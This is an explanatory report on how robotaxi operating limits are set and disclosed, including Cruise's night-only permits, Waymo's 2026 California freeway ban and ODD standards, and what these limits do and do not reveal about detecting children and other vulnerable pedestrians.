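# Operating limits on robotaxis, such as night-only service, and what they show about detecting children and other vulnerable pedestrians

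## Robotaxis, their operating limits and the people most at risk

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and is driven by an automated system instead of a person. Every robotaxi service has operating limits, which restrict when, where or how it runs. Examples include a fixed service area, a maximum speed and a ban on driving in heavy fog. Some services also run only during set hours.

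On 1 February 2022 Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, opened its driverless cars to the public in San Francisco, with no human in the car who could take over the driving. Cruise had only a handful of cars available (Hetzner, 2022, *Fancy a spin in a robotaxi?*). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which permits driverless cars on the road, let Cruise run the service only between 10 at night and 6 in the morning, when there is little traffic and few pedestrians (Vanian, 2022, *Why Cruise’s self-driving cars are still in first gear*). The cars also had to stay under 30 miles per hour and out of heavy rain and fog.

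Those are also the hours when almost no children are on the street, which might suggest that Cruise kept its cars off the road by day because they could not cope with children. Documents leaked in 2023 supported this reading. They showed that Cruise had cut daytime driving to encounter fewer children, whom its software could not reliably tell from adults. But the documents concern one company at one time, and most operating limits have no leaked documents to explain them. Permits, the theory of risk by day and night, controlled tests, crash records and investigated collisions all help show what an outsider can infer from a limit alone.

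Night-only service does not by itself show that a robotaxi had trouble detecting children. A regulator's caution or a business plan might explain the hours just as well as something the car could not do. Even if the car did have difficulty by day, children might not have been the cause, since San Francisco also has more delivery trucks, cyclists and roadworks in daylight. Nor did Cruise's permits ever require its cars to stay off the streets during the day. A Cruise spokesperson told The Verge, in an article that techyes has reposted, that the night hours applied only to paid driverless rides for the public. Cruise could go on testing around the clock, with or without a driver, so a child in San Francisco could have met a Cruise car in the afternoon.

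### Automated driving systems and Level 4

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering association SAE International. It defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis. The word "sustained" excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only briefly and leaves the driving to a person.

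J3016, which SAE International revised in September 2026, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a person supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it raises an alert. At Level 4, the system drives and deals with its own failures, with no human on standby, but only within a limited set of conditions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes Level 4 in brief as "automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". If one of its computers fails, a Level 4 car has to switch to a spare or get itself to safety, for instance by pulling on to the shoulder, turning on its hazard lights and summoning help. A Level 5 car would do the same on any road and in any weather that a competent human driver could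 manage.

Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, classes its system as Level 4, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and orders recalls.

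SAE levels describe who does the driving, not how well. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International acknowledges in the 2021 edition of J3016 that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify it. The 2026 edition states explicitly that J3016 is not a safety standard. "Level 4" on a company's website is therefore no evidence that the car will detect a five-year-old.

A Level 4 car can also get help from a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, that person sends information or advice to a driverless car when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The person does not steer or brake. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that seems too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed.

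### The operational design domain

The "defined conditions" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain (ODD). The 2021 edition defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions", and whether certain kinds of traffic or road must be present or absent. A system has one ODD, which can include many variables, and it works as its makers intended only when every variable is within bounds. For example, a car on a permitted street at a permitted speed is still outside its ODD if the fog is too thick.

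Engineers can make Level 4 easier to reach by limiting the conditions in which a vehicle operates. Airport shuttles reached it decades ago because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep people out of the way. A robotaxi on city streets has no such barriers, so its designers have to simplify the task in other ways.

Operating limits can include time of day, though they usually restrict vehicles to daylight rather than night. Two of the examples SAE International gives under its definition of these limits, a vehicle confined to a military base and a truck collecting parts from a seaport, may drive only in daylight. A daylight rule presumably has to do with what the sensors can detect. A night-only rule must have another reason, most likely that less happens on the street at night. Driving only at night reduces a vehicle's exposure to children and to nearly everyone else on foot.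 Exposure means how often a vehicle meets a given hazard, for example the number of encounters with children per mile.

SAE International holds that the limits of an operational design domain (ODD) generally reflect the technological capability of the system. In a footnote to the same passage, it adds that manufacturers may also set these limits according to "business considerations unrelated to technological limitations", such as revenue potential and their strategy for managing risk. Nobody outside the company can tell from a limit alone whether the reason for it was technological or commercial.

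### Design, permit and choice

The word "restriction" can mean three things: the conditions engineers designed a system for, the conditions in which a regulator permits it to operate, or the service a company chooses to offer. Cruise had all three between October 2020 and February 2022, and each was different from the others.

The cars' design set the widest operating limits. AutoVision News' *Cruise Receives Authorization to Test Driverless Vehicles on Public Roads* reports that when the DMV first allowed Cruise to test up to five cars in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, the agency described them as designed for roads with speed limits of up to 30 miles per hour, at all times of the day and night, but not in heavy rain or fog.

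Cruise's permit for commercial service was narrower. On 30 September 2021 California DMV (2021) authorized Cruise to operate on surface streets in designated parts of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On the same day it authorized Waymo to operate in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties at up to 65 miles per hour, with no stated limit on hours. The DMV therefore had no general rule restricting robotaxis to night, and the difference came from something about Cruise's application or its cars.

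Cruise initially offered a narrower service than its permit allowed. Engadget reported that the first public rides ran from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m., two hours less than permitted, and only in parts of Chinatown, Haight-Ashbury, Pacific Heights and the Richmond District. A Cruise spokesperson said the company ran the service at night to have the most impact, which is a business reason, at least as stated publicly.

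So engineers had designed the car to run twenty-four hours a day, the state allowed it to work commercially for eight, and the company ran it for six. The 2020 description comes from a testing permit and records what the maker intended, so it does not show that the car was fit for daytime or that caution alone held it back. Under University of York guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems, a developer that cannot demonstrate enough safety within the defined operating conditions may have to restrict them further. A night-only permit may therefore mean that the car cannot handle the day, or that the company cannot yet prove that it can, and the hours alone do not show which.

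Limits can also carry over from one permit to the next. On 28 February 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2022), which permits robotaxis to carry passengers, let Cruise charge fares in cars with a safety driver on board. The permit again limited Cruise to 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., while Waymo could carry passengers at any time. A trained person ready to brake should make up for much of any weakness in detecting children, yet Cruise's hours stayed the same. This is probably because the CPUC requires applicants to hold a DMV deployment permit, and Cruise's already contained the night hours.

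### Children and other people outside the car

Traffic-safety specialists use the term "vulnerable road users" (VRUs) for people outside vehicles, such as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users, because nothing around their bodies absorbs the impact of a collision. Cruise called children "small VRUs" in its internal documents.

Children are harder for a car to avoid than adults, mainly because they are short and move without warning. A five-year-old stands about three and a half feet tall and an ordinary parked sedan a little under five, so a car that hides an adult up to the chest hides a young child completely. Children also run after balls and friends, turn back halfway across, and judge the speed of traffic badly. This leaves a car very little time to stop. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 44 feet every second and needs roughly 42 feet to stop under hard braking on a dry road. At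 20 miles per hour, it covers about 29 feet every second and needs about 19 to stop. If a child comes out from between parked cars 40 feet ahead, a car doing 30 will still be moving when it reaches the child, even if the brakes go on at once, while a car doing 20 can stop if the system reacts within about seven tenths of a second.

Other pedestrians are hard to detect or predict for different reasons. Wheelchair users sit at about a child's height, and their outline and movement differ from those of someone walking. A blind pedestrian may step out without seeing the car, and cannot respond to its lights or see what it is about to do. People lying or crouching in the road, after a fall or to pick something up, lack the upright shape by which drivers and software usually recognize a person. Night-only service reduces encounters with children, but it does not avoid all of these people, since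 someone may collapse in the road at 2 a.m.

To avoid hitting any of these people, an automated driving system first has to detect that something is there and locate it. It then has to classify what it detected, for example as a pedestrian, or as a child rather than an adult. It also has to predict where the person will be over the next few seconds, and choose a speed that accounts for what it has found and what the parked cars might be hiding.

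"Cannot cope with children" might describe a failure at any of these steps, with very different consequences. A system that mistakes a child for a small adult may still brake in time, while one that labels everyone correctly may still drive too fast past a row of parked vans. Cruise's documents describe trouble telling children from adults, which is a classification weakness and does not by itself show that the cars failed to see children at all. The standard measure of detection is the miss rate, the share of people present whom a detector fails to find. Outcomes on the road are measured by crashes, but crash counts mean little without data on exposure and a human benchmark, the crash rate or response of human drivers in comparable conditions.

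### Who runs robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead of other robotaxi companies in the United States. By September 2026 it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), with more than 4,000 vehicles and over 500,000 rides a week (MATR, 2026, *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities*). In late October it began adding nearly 250 square miles across five existing markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla's service had reached eight cities in Texas, Florida and California by early November (闫, 2026, *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营*). IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists seven cities where no monitor rides in the car, all in Texas and Florida. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, against more than 200 million for Waymo,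 but it is unclear whether Tesla's total includes supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Zoox, a smaller competitor backed by Amazon, was starting supervised tests in Houston and San Diego in September. Cruise left the business after General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

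## How operating limits are set and what the public is told

### Writing down an operational design domain

An operational design domain starts as a written list of the conditions the car has to handle. Engineers use the list to plan tests, apply for permits and program the car to recognize when it should stop. Two standards give testers and regulators a common vocabulary so that they interpret the list the same way. The British Standards Institution published PAS 1883 in 2020. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 34503, which builds on it.

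Both standards sort conditions into three groups. Scenery covers things that don't move, such as the zones where the car may drive, types of road and junction, tunnels, bridges and temporary structures like roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, fog and smoke, light, and the data connections the car depends on. Dynamic elements cover the car's own speed and everything that moves around it, including traffic density and the kinds of road user present. The standards define the terms, but the maker decides how wide the domain should be.

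This example describes an invented night-only city service, with limits loosely modeled on Cruise's. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser pulses.

| Group | Attribute | Entry | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | Mapped streets inside a fixed boundary | Position on its map |
| Scenery | Road type | Surface streets with limits up to 30 mph, no freeways | Map |
| Scenery | Roadworks | Single-lane closures only | Cameras, lidar, alerts from the city |
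| Environment | Hours | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Clock |
| Environment | Light | Night, on streets with working lamps | Cameras |
| Environment | Weather | Light rain, visibility of at least 500 feet | Sensors, weather service |
| Environment | Connection | Working link to remote assistance | The link itself |
| Moving objects | Other road users | Motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | Cameras, radar, lidar |
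| Moving objects | Own speed | Up to 30 mph | Wheel sensors |

Operating hours fit awkwardly into PAS 1883, which classes night as a lighting condition, under illumination. Poor light mostly makes cameras less effective. A night-only operator accepts it in exchange for emptier streets, but the table has no place to record that reason. Pedestrians appear without qualification, so on paper the car has to handle children as well as adults at 11 p.m.

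### Could "no children present" be an entry?

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which supplies the definitions for the state's current rules, follows SAE International in letting an operating domain depend on the "presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". Nothing in these definitions stops a maker from specifying a domain in which all pedestrians are adults.

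An entry such as "no children present" is a problem because the car itself has to enforce it. A Level 4 car must detect when it has left its domain and then bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition. To comply with this entry, the car would have to find every child nearby and distinguish each one from an adult. If it can do this reliably, it has little need for the entry, but otherwise it will drive outside its domain without detecting that it has left.

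A car does not need to identify children with certainty, because it could treat every short or doubtful figure as a child. It would then make many needless stops for short adults and wheelchair users. But a car that slows or stops in time for anyone who might be a child already has a way of dealing with children, so its maker could drop the exclusion.

Timing is another difficulty with excluding children from a car's operating domain. Fog usually thickens over minutes, so a car has time to pull over. A child can step out from between parked vans in about a second, which puts the car outside its domain with the child perhaps 40 feet away. The car would then have to make an emergency stop for a child, and its ability to do that is what is in doubt.

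A maker that wants its cars to avoid children has to limit them by a proxy, usually a clock time or a line on a map. The car can check both almost without error, but a proxy only makes meeting a child less likely, and a car operating within its limits at 11 p.m. may still occasionally meet one. A proxy also hides the reason for the limit. A rule against driving near schools at the start and end of the school day would show the reason more clearly than night-only hours, since it has few explanations other than children. PAS 1883 allows for such a rule by listing school zones among the zones an operating domain can include or exclude.

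### Applying for a permit in California

According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a press release on the current rules, a company must test its robotaxis with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles at each stage, before applying for commercial deployment. The rules, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require the manufacturer to drive those miles throughout the intended operating domain. For a night-only service, the test miles are driven at night, so a company that applies for narrower hours can meet the requirement with fewer encounters with children.

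The company then states its domain and certifies that it has designed the cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. It must also list the commonly occurring or restricted conditions, including weather, traffic and "other known domain constraints", under which the cars are either designed not to operate or "unable to operate reliably". This is the closest the rules come to requiring a company to admit a weakness. A company that knew its cars handled children unreliably would arguably have to list children. But because both kinds of condition go on the same list, a company can name a condition without saying whether the car fails in it or the company merely chose to exclude it.

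The application includes a description of the safety case, which is the maker's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The description has to include the intended use, and may list the likely hazards and the types of interaction with "other road users". The maker does not have to submit all the evidence. The California DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous" and that it wanted an account of how the evidence supports the argument. It also declined to prescribe a single safety standard because it recognizes that no overarching one exists. A company could therefore satisfy the rules with a good general account of how its cars avoid pedestrians, without ever reporting how often they fail to detect children.

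The maker also certifies that it designed the system to detect and respond to roadway situations in line with traffic law, and that it has concluded from its own tests that the cars are safe for public roads. Whoever completes a plan or report signs it under penalty of perjury, and a maker that misrepresents safety information risks immediate suspension. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts. It approves the application if the maker has submitted everything required and has tested enough to satisfy the DMV that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company must also notify local authorities in writing of the domain, the roads it will use, the start date and the days and times of operation, but it has no duty to explain the hours.

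The company has to apply again to change the hours on its permit, with an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles in the intended domain. A fleet of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in five days. The company needs the same kind of application to add a new area or road type, or to remove a restricted condition.

A company with a broad permit has much more freedom to restrict itself. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which the CPUC publishes, covers all speed limits, all hours and every type of road a ride might need, and rules out driverless operation only when snow or ice is widespread on the roadway. Waymo also reserves the right to adjust its operations, which may be "restricted during certain times of day, around certain road features" or in some weather, but it does not list these adjustments. The published domain would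 be the same if Waymo kept its cars away from schools at 3 p.m. Cruise's cut to its daytime driving was also self-imposed.

The CPUC's review comes after the DMV's and is narrower. Besides the fare permit, the CPUC requires a Passenger Safety Plan, which concerns the people inside the car. After the DMV approved a larger service area on 21 November 2025, Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* asked the CPUC to approve an updated plan. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) granted approval on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision. That review did not include a second check on how the cars behave around pedestrians, which remains the DMV's responsibility.

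### What the 2026 rules changed

The DMV announced the current rules on 28 April 2026. They opened the state to heavy driverless trucks, expanded data reporting and let police send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The biggest change to operating limits is that the DMV can now impose targeted restrictions instead of a full suspension. It can limit a company's fleet size, service area, road types, hours, speeds and the weather it drives in, or require a person in the car. The DMV could, for example, confine a robotaxi company to night driving or bar it from driving during school hours.

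Most such restrictions need 30 days' notice. The DMV can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that someone may suffer a severe injury before the DMV can finish investigating. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction applies in the meantime. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem.

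City officials gained a more limited power. In an emergency they can mark out an area, and within two minutes the company must tell its cars to leave or avoid it. The rules define an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence, so officials can't use the power for predictable events such as the end of the school day.

Children appear indirectly in the DMV's reasons for a limit on heavy trucks. Driverless trucks may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less unless those roads lie on a direct route between places such as depots and fueling stations. The DMV justified this by the complexity of places like "residential neighborhoods, school zones, and urban cores". It explained its reasons because a rule for a whole class of vehicles goes through public comment and ends with a written explanation. A limit that one company proposes for its own cars has no such published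 explanation, even when the motive is the same.

### The freeway order of November 2026

The DMV used its new powers against the largest operator within seven months. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway, and the order became public on 17 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo told reporters that it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so the ban is narrower than headlines such as *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) suggest. Waymo's service on surface streets also continued.

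Two incidents happened just before the order. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the cars posed an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into zones where construction crews were working. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. The legal test is based on the likelihood of severe injury, so the DMV did not have to wait for a crash.

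The DMV issued its order in November, but people sometimes date it to June because of an earlier episode. Waymo paused freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reported that in June the company filed a voluntary federal recall covering nearly 4,000 robotaxis and citing 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Freeway rides resumed in late July with updated software. In November, the DMV cited the failure of "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after incidents on 18 May, though it is unclear whether those restrictions were the DMV's or Waymo's own.

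The November order was still in force when Potter wrote on 18 November, and the DMV had given no timeline for lifting it. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that before the order is lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain.

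An outsider can infer more from this limit than from Cruise's night hours, because the regulator imposed it for a stated cause and set out what would end it. It also illustrates that a declared domain shows only what the company believes its cars can handle. Waymo's published domain in August included freeways, with no exception for construction zones, so the November failures happened in conditions Waymo had presented as within its cars' design. The same caution applies to the word "pedestrians" in any domain that includes city streets.

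Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the California DMV has no authority. The limit in Phoenix is therefore the company's own choice, and riders there can connect it to the construction zones only because the California regulator gave its reasons.

### Other jurisdictions

Outside California, the main differences are in who approves a robotaxi's domain and at what point.

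Texas required little of operators for years, and a 2017 state law bars its cities from making their own rules for automated cars, so Austin could ask Waymo to stop driving during school hours but could not order it to. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, introduced a state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles, which the Texas DMV can suspend or restrict. Enforcement began in May 2026. Applicants declare, among other things, that their vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, but they do not submit a safety case as they would in California.

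The federal government does not approve a robotaxi's operating conditions before service begins. A recall can create an operating limit, as Waymo's did in June, but only after something has gone wrong.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorization to specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle can drive itself safely. The law measures safety against careful and competent human drivers. The government aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026 under a separate permit.

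In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 lets makers seek type approval, which covers a design instead of each individual car. The maker declares the operational design domain, and the authority assesses the system against it. As adopted in 2022, the regulation capped approvals at 1,500 vehicles of a type per year and left member states in charge of local transport services. The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which a working group in Geneva approved in draft in January 2026, relies on a safety case, an audit of the maker's safety management, and monitoring once the cars are in use. Both approaches give officials detailed evidence about the domain, but the public does not necessarily receive it.

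Chinese cities issue permits in stages, typically for tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, then paid rides, all on roads or in districts that the city designates. Shenzhen passed the country's first local law of this kind in 2022, and Beijing's took effect in April 2025. Because the government decides where the cars can operate, the boundary of a Chinese service is even weaker evidence of what the cars can do than a boundary the operator chose.

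### What operators publish and what they withhold

The public can read the conditions of a California permit, which is how Cruise's hours became known. For Waymo, the CPUC posts the full statement of the operational design domain. Companies also publish safety reports. Since 2017 NHTSA has invited makers to release a voluntary self-assessment and has suggested the operational design domain as one of the topics, but it does not approve the contents, and the companies decide how much to include. These reports are useful for learning what a company believes its cars can do, but they are a poor source on what the cars do badly.

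Companies have less control over what crash reports contain. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, last amended in June 2025, companies must report specified crashes in which an automated driving system was in use, and NHTSA publishes the data. One field records whether the car was within its operational design domain, but the answer is not always public, and a yes or no does not show what the limits were. Another field, for what the car hit, has an entry for pedestrians but none for children, so readers can tell that a child was hit only if the written narrative mentions it.

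Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three parts of a crash report as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the narrative. NHTSA then redacts them from the public file. In 2025 Tesla withheld the narratives of its Austin robotaxi crashes, while Waymo's were generally public. A redacted report gives the date, place and severity of the crash, but readers cannot tell from it whether the car was outside its limits or whether the pedestrian was a child.

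California's DMV gets more, because the 2026 rules require companies to give it the full NHTSA report. The DMV can also demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, including camera footage that shows how the system was tracking the objects around it. That footage could show whether and when a car had detected a child, but Article 3.8 does not require its publication.

Article 3.8 does not require an operator to explain a limit it has set itself or to report how its cars perform around children, whom the article does not mention. Operators must report each car's total miles, but not how many were driven by day or near schools, so the reports do not measure exposure to children. The Texas authorization does not require such reasons or figures either, and the NHTSA order covers only crashes.

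Companies defend secrecy mainly on competitive grounds. In January 2022 Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing parts of its permit application, including how its cars handle emergencies and San Francisco's tunnels, sharp curves and steep hills. Waymo argued that these were trade secrets and that disclosure would discourage companies from being candid with the regulator. A Sacramento judge sided with Waymo the following month. Tesla has made a related argument about its crash data, saying competitors could use the details to work out how well each version of its system performs.

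The argument about candor deserves some weight, because companies may tell the DMV less if it publishes everything, and it needs frank answers about weaknesses to set sensible limits. The competitive argument is convincing for software versions and test methods, but much weaker for the reason behind a limit, since a rival gains little by learning that a company avoids school drop-off and pick-up times. Disclosing that reason could hurt the company's reputation, but pedestrians have a stronger claim to the information than competitors do.

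In *Comments on Draft Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2024), the California Bicycle Coalition (CalBike) urged the DMV to make companies treat vulnerable road users as a distinct class in their safety cases, with evidence that the cars can predict the unusual ways people walk and ride. It also asked the DMV to compile and publish the parts of safety cases that deal with cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Publishing only those parts would let outsiders compare how each operator handles people on foot while keeping companies' software secret. CalBike named cyclists, pedestrians and people using mobility devices but did not single out children.

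CalBike's letter also asked that companies flag every disengagement involving a vulnerable road user. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode, for instance because a test driver takes over. The DMV instead abolished disengagement reports, saying they mixed routine precautions with real faults and offered no meaningful insight into safety. The replacement reports cover system failures, meaning malfunctions that stop the software from driving reliably. The old reports were a poor measure because companies differed in how readily their drivers took over. But a test driver who brakes because the car has not slowed for a child may be correcting a misjudgment rather than a malfunction, and that event may now go unreported unless the braking is hard enough to count under a separate rule. The final definition of a safety case still refers only to "other road users".

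## Limits on hours, places and weather, and the reasons operators give

Cruise chose its night hours before any regulator approved them, so to explain them, one has to start with the company. McFarland reported for CNN, in *GM's robotaxis are only coming out after dark*, that Cruise had applied only for those hours. In March 2022 Vanian correctly described them as a DMV restriction, but this made them sound like the state's idea.

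### Cruise's permits from 2021 to 2023

Cruise moved from free to paid rides in steps and needed approval from both state agencies. In June 2021 the CPUC (2021) admitted it to a pilot program that gave the public free rides in driverless test cars. In September the DMV issued Cruise a commercial permit that restricted only paid driverless rides to night hours. The rides Cruise opened to the public in February 2022 were free, so the permit may not have required Cruise to run them at night.

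On 5 November 2021 Cruise asked the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides in up to 30 cars. San Francisco's transport agencies wanted the commission to limit any approval to the initial area, fleet and hours, and to make Cruise file again before changing them. In its reply, Cruise (2021) argued that the DMV, not the commission, had authority over its operating domain, and said it planned to cover the whole city eventually. Cruise defended its freedom to change the hours but did not explain why it had chosen them.

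The reply does explain one of Cruise's other limits. The map in its application marked some streets in yellow because of city programs such as Slow Streets, under which San Francisco discouraged through traffic so that people could walk and cycle in the road. It used red for the streets and areas that Cruise itself had excluded from its initial domain, with no reason given. Both limits probably kept the cars away from some children.

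The CPUC approved Cruise's application on 2 June 2022 in *Resolution TL-19137* (2022). Cruise could charge for driverless rides on selected surface streets outside the dense downtown core, at up to 30 miles per hour, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Its cars could not use lanes with light rail or cross active heavy-rail lines. The CPUC also ruled out service in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow.

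The commission had little evidence, because companies in its pilot programs had driven fewer than 2 million miles with passengers. Cruise accounted for less than 1 percent of that, or under 20,000 miles. Commission staff acknowledged that they could not describe the net effect of automated cars on safety. They sided with the city on one point, that Cruise would need approval of a new Passenger Safety Plan before it expanded its hours, area, speeds or weather conditions. Cruise objected that this was a new requirement and would not make passengers safer.

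Six months later, on 16 December 2022, Cruise asked for the whole city, at all hours, at up to 35 miles per hour. The CPUC already allowed it to charge for driverless rides at night in part of the city, charge for rides with a safety driver anywhere at any hour, and give free driverless rides anywhere at any hour. According to Engadget's *Cruise self-driving taxis now operate around the clock in San Francisco*, employees had been riding by day for months when Cruise opened daytime rides to selected members of the public in April 2023, mainly in Pacific Heights, the Richmond and the Sunset. By then the night limit affected only which driverless rides Cruise could charge for.

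San Francisco opposed the expansion. Callers to 911 had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between 29 May and 31 December 2022, most of them involving Cruise. The city also described cars that had blocked buses and run over a fire hose. It asked the commission to keep the service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed increments.

The CPUC approved Cruise's request on 10 August 2023 in *Resolution TL-19145*. It declined to alter an operating domain that the DMV had already approved, and it cited Cruise's good record of five collisions, none with injuries, under the paid driverless permit since June 2022. Cruise had built that record at night on selected streets, so it was weak evidence about paid daytime service. In a CPUC press release, Commissioner John Reynolds said that the data to compare automated cars with human drivers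 did not yet exist. Cruise cut its daytime fleet later that month.

### The reasons given at the time

Cruise's public reason for starting at night was demand. "We are starting where we think we can have the greatest impact," its spokeswoman Tiffany Testo told McFarland. She said that drivers at night are tired, distracted or drunk, and that passengers have the fewest safe alternatives then. She declined to say when Cruise might apply to run in daylight, when there would be far more customers.

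The experts McFarland consulted gave a different reason. Late at night a robotaxi meets few pedestrians, cyclists or other cars, and construction sites are usually idle. Srinivas Peeta, an engineering professor at Georgia Tech, thought a night launch could make sense for a technology still in development, partly because a car that gets stuck and blocks the road at night inconveniences fewer people.

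The California DMV gave no reason for the limits when it announced the permit, and only listed the hours, speed and weather. The CPUC came closest to an official explanation. It found that the domain included "only lower-traffic, overnight hours" in a limited area, which limited the safety risks. Its main concern was people getting in and out of the cars, since Cruise's cars sometimes stopped in a traffic lane to let passengers board, which is more dangerous on a busy street. An Associated Press report carried by CBS News in June 2022 linked the restrictions to places and times with less traffic and fewer pedestrians.

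The commission's two resolutions, the DMV's announcement and Testo's statement to CNN do not mention children. The commission's silence is weak evidence, however, because the commission reviews passenger safety and leaves the cars' driving ability to the DMV. If Cruise disclosed any difficulty with children to a regulator, it most likely did so in its DMV application, where the rules required it to describe conditions in which its cars could not operate. The DMV's announcement did not include that list.

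Cruise also changed its explanation for running at night. In 2022 it presented the hours as an opportunity. In February 2023, when it was answering the city's objections and needed to seem careful, it presented them as a precaution, telling the CPUC that it had already taken an incremental approach and citing its limited first service as proof. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can start small out of caution and also look for customers who need a ride home from a bar.

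### Five services compared

Cruise's hours look stranger next to those of other operators. The table describes Tesla's, Zoox's and Baidu's services at or near launch, when their limits were tightest. Baidu, the Chinese search company, calls its robotaxi service Apollo Go.

| Service | Hours | Area | Speed and roads | Weather | Who set the limits | Reason given | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
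| Cruise, San Francisco (paid driverless rides) | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Selected streets outside the downtown core | Surface streets, up to 30 mph | No heavy rain, fog or smoke; no hail, sleet or snow | Cruise applied; DMV and CPUC approved | Greatest impact (Cruise); lower traffic (CPUC) | August 2023: all hours, whole city, 35 mph |
| Waymo, San Francisco Bay Area | All hours | At first, parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties | Up to 65 mph; no driverless freeway trips from 11 November 2026 | In early 2022, no heavy rain or fog; by August 2026, no widespread snow or ice | Waymo applied, DMV and CPUC approved; DMV alone for freeways; Waymo for storm pauses | Construction zones (freeways); flooding (storms) | Weather limits loosened; freeway order still in force on 18 November 2026 |
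| Tesla, Austin (June 2025) | 6 a.m. to midnight | Part of the city, without the airport | City streets, avoiding hard intersections | Service could stop in bad weather | Tesla | Caution | Area grew from July 2025; eight cities by November 2026 |
| Zoox, Las Vegas | Day only at first | Around the Strip | Up to 45 mph from March 2024 | Light rain from March 2024 | Zoox | Gradual expansion | Night driving added March 2024; public rides from September 2025 |
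| Baidu Apollo Go, Wuhan (August 2022) | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | About 5 square miles | Designated roads in a development zone | Unclear | City, on Baidu's application | Permit stages | 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. from December 2022; round the clock in parts of the city from 2024 |

Cruise is the only one of the five that began at night. Baidu and Zoox started in daylight, and Tesla closed its service between midnight and 6 a.m. In the summer of 2022, Baidu's driverless taxis ran during office hours in Wuhan, while Cruise's paid ones ran only at night in San Francisco. Cruise's night hours do not show that its cars could not cope with children, since by the same reasoning Baidu's office hours would show that its cars could. Baidu may have kept office hours only because its cameras worked better in daylight, or because the city wanted its officials awake while the cars were out. Those hours also avoided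 the morning rush, when children walk to school.

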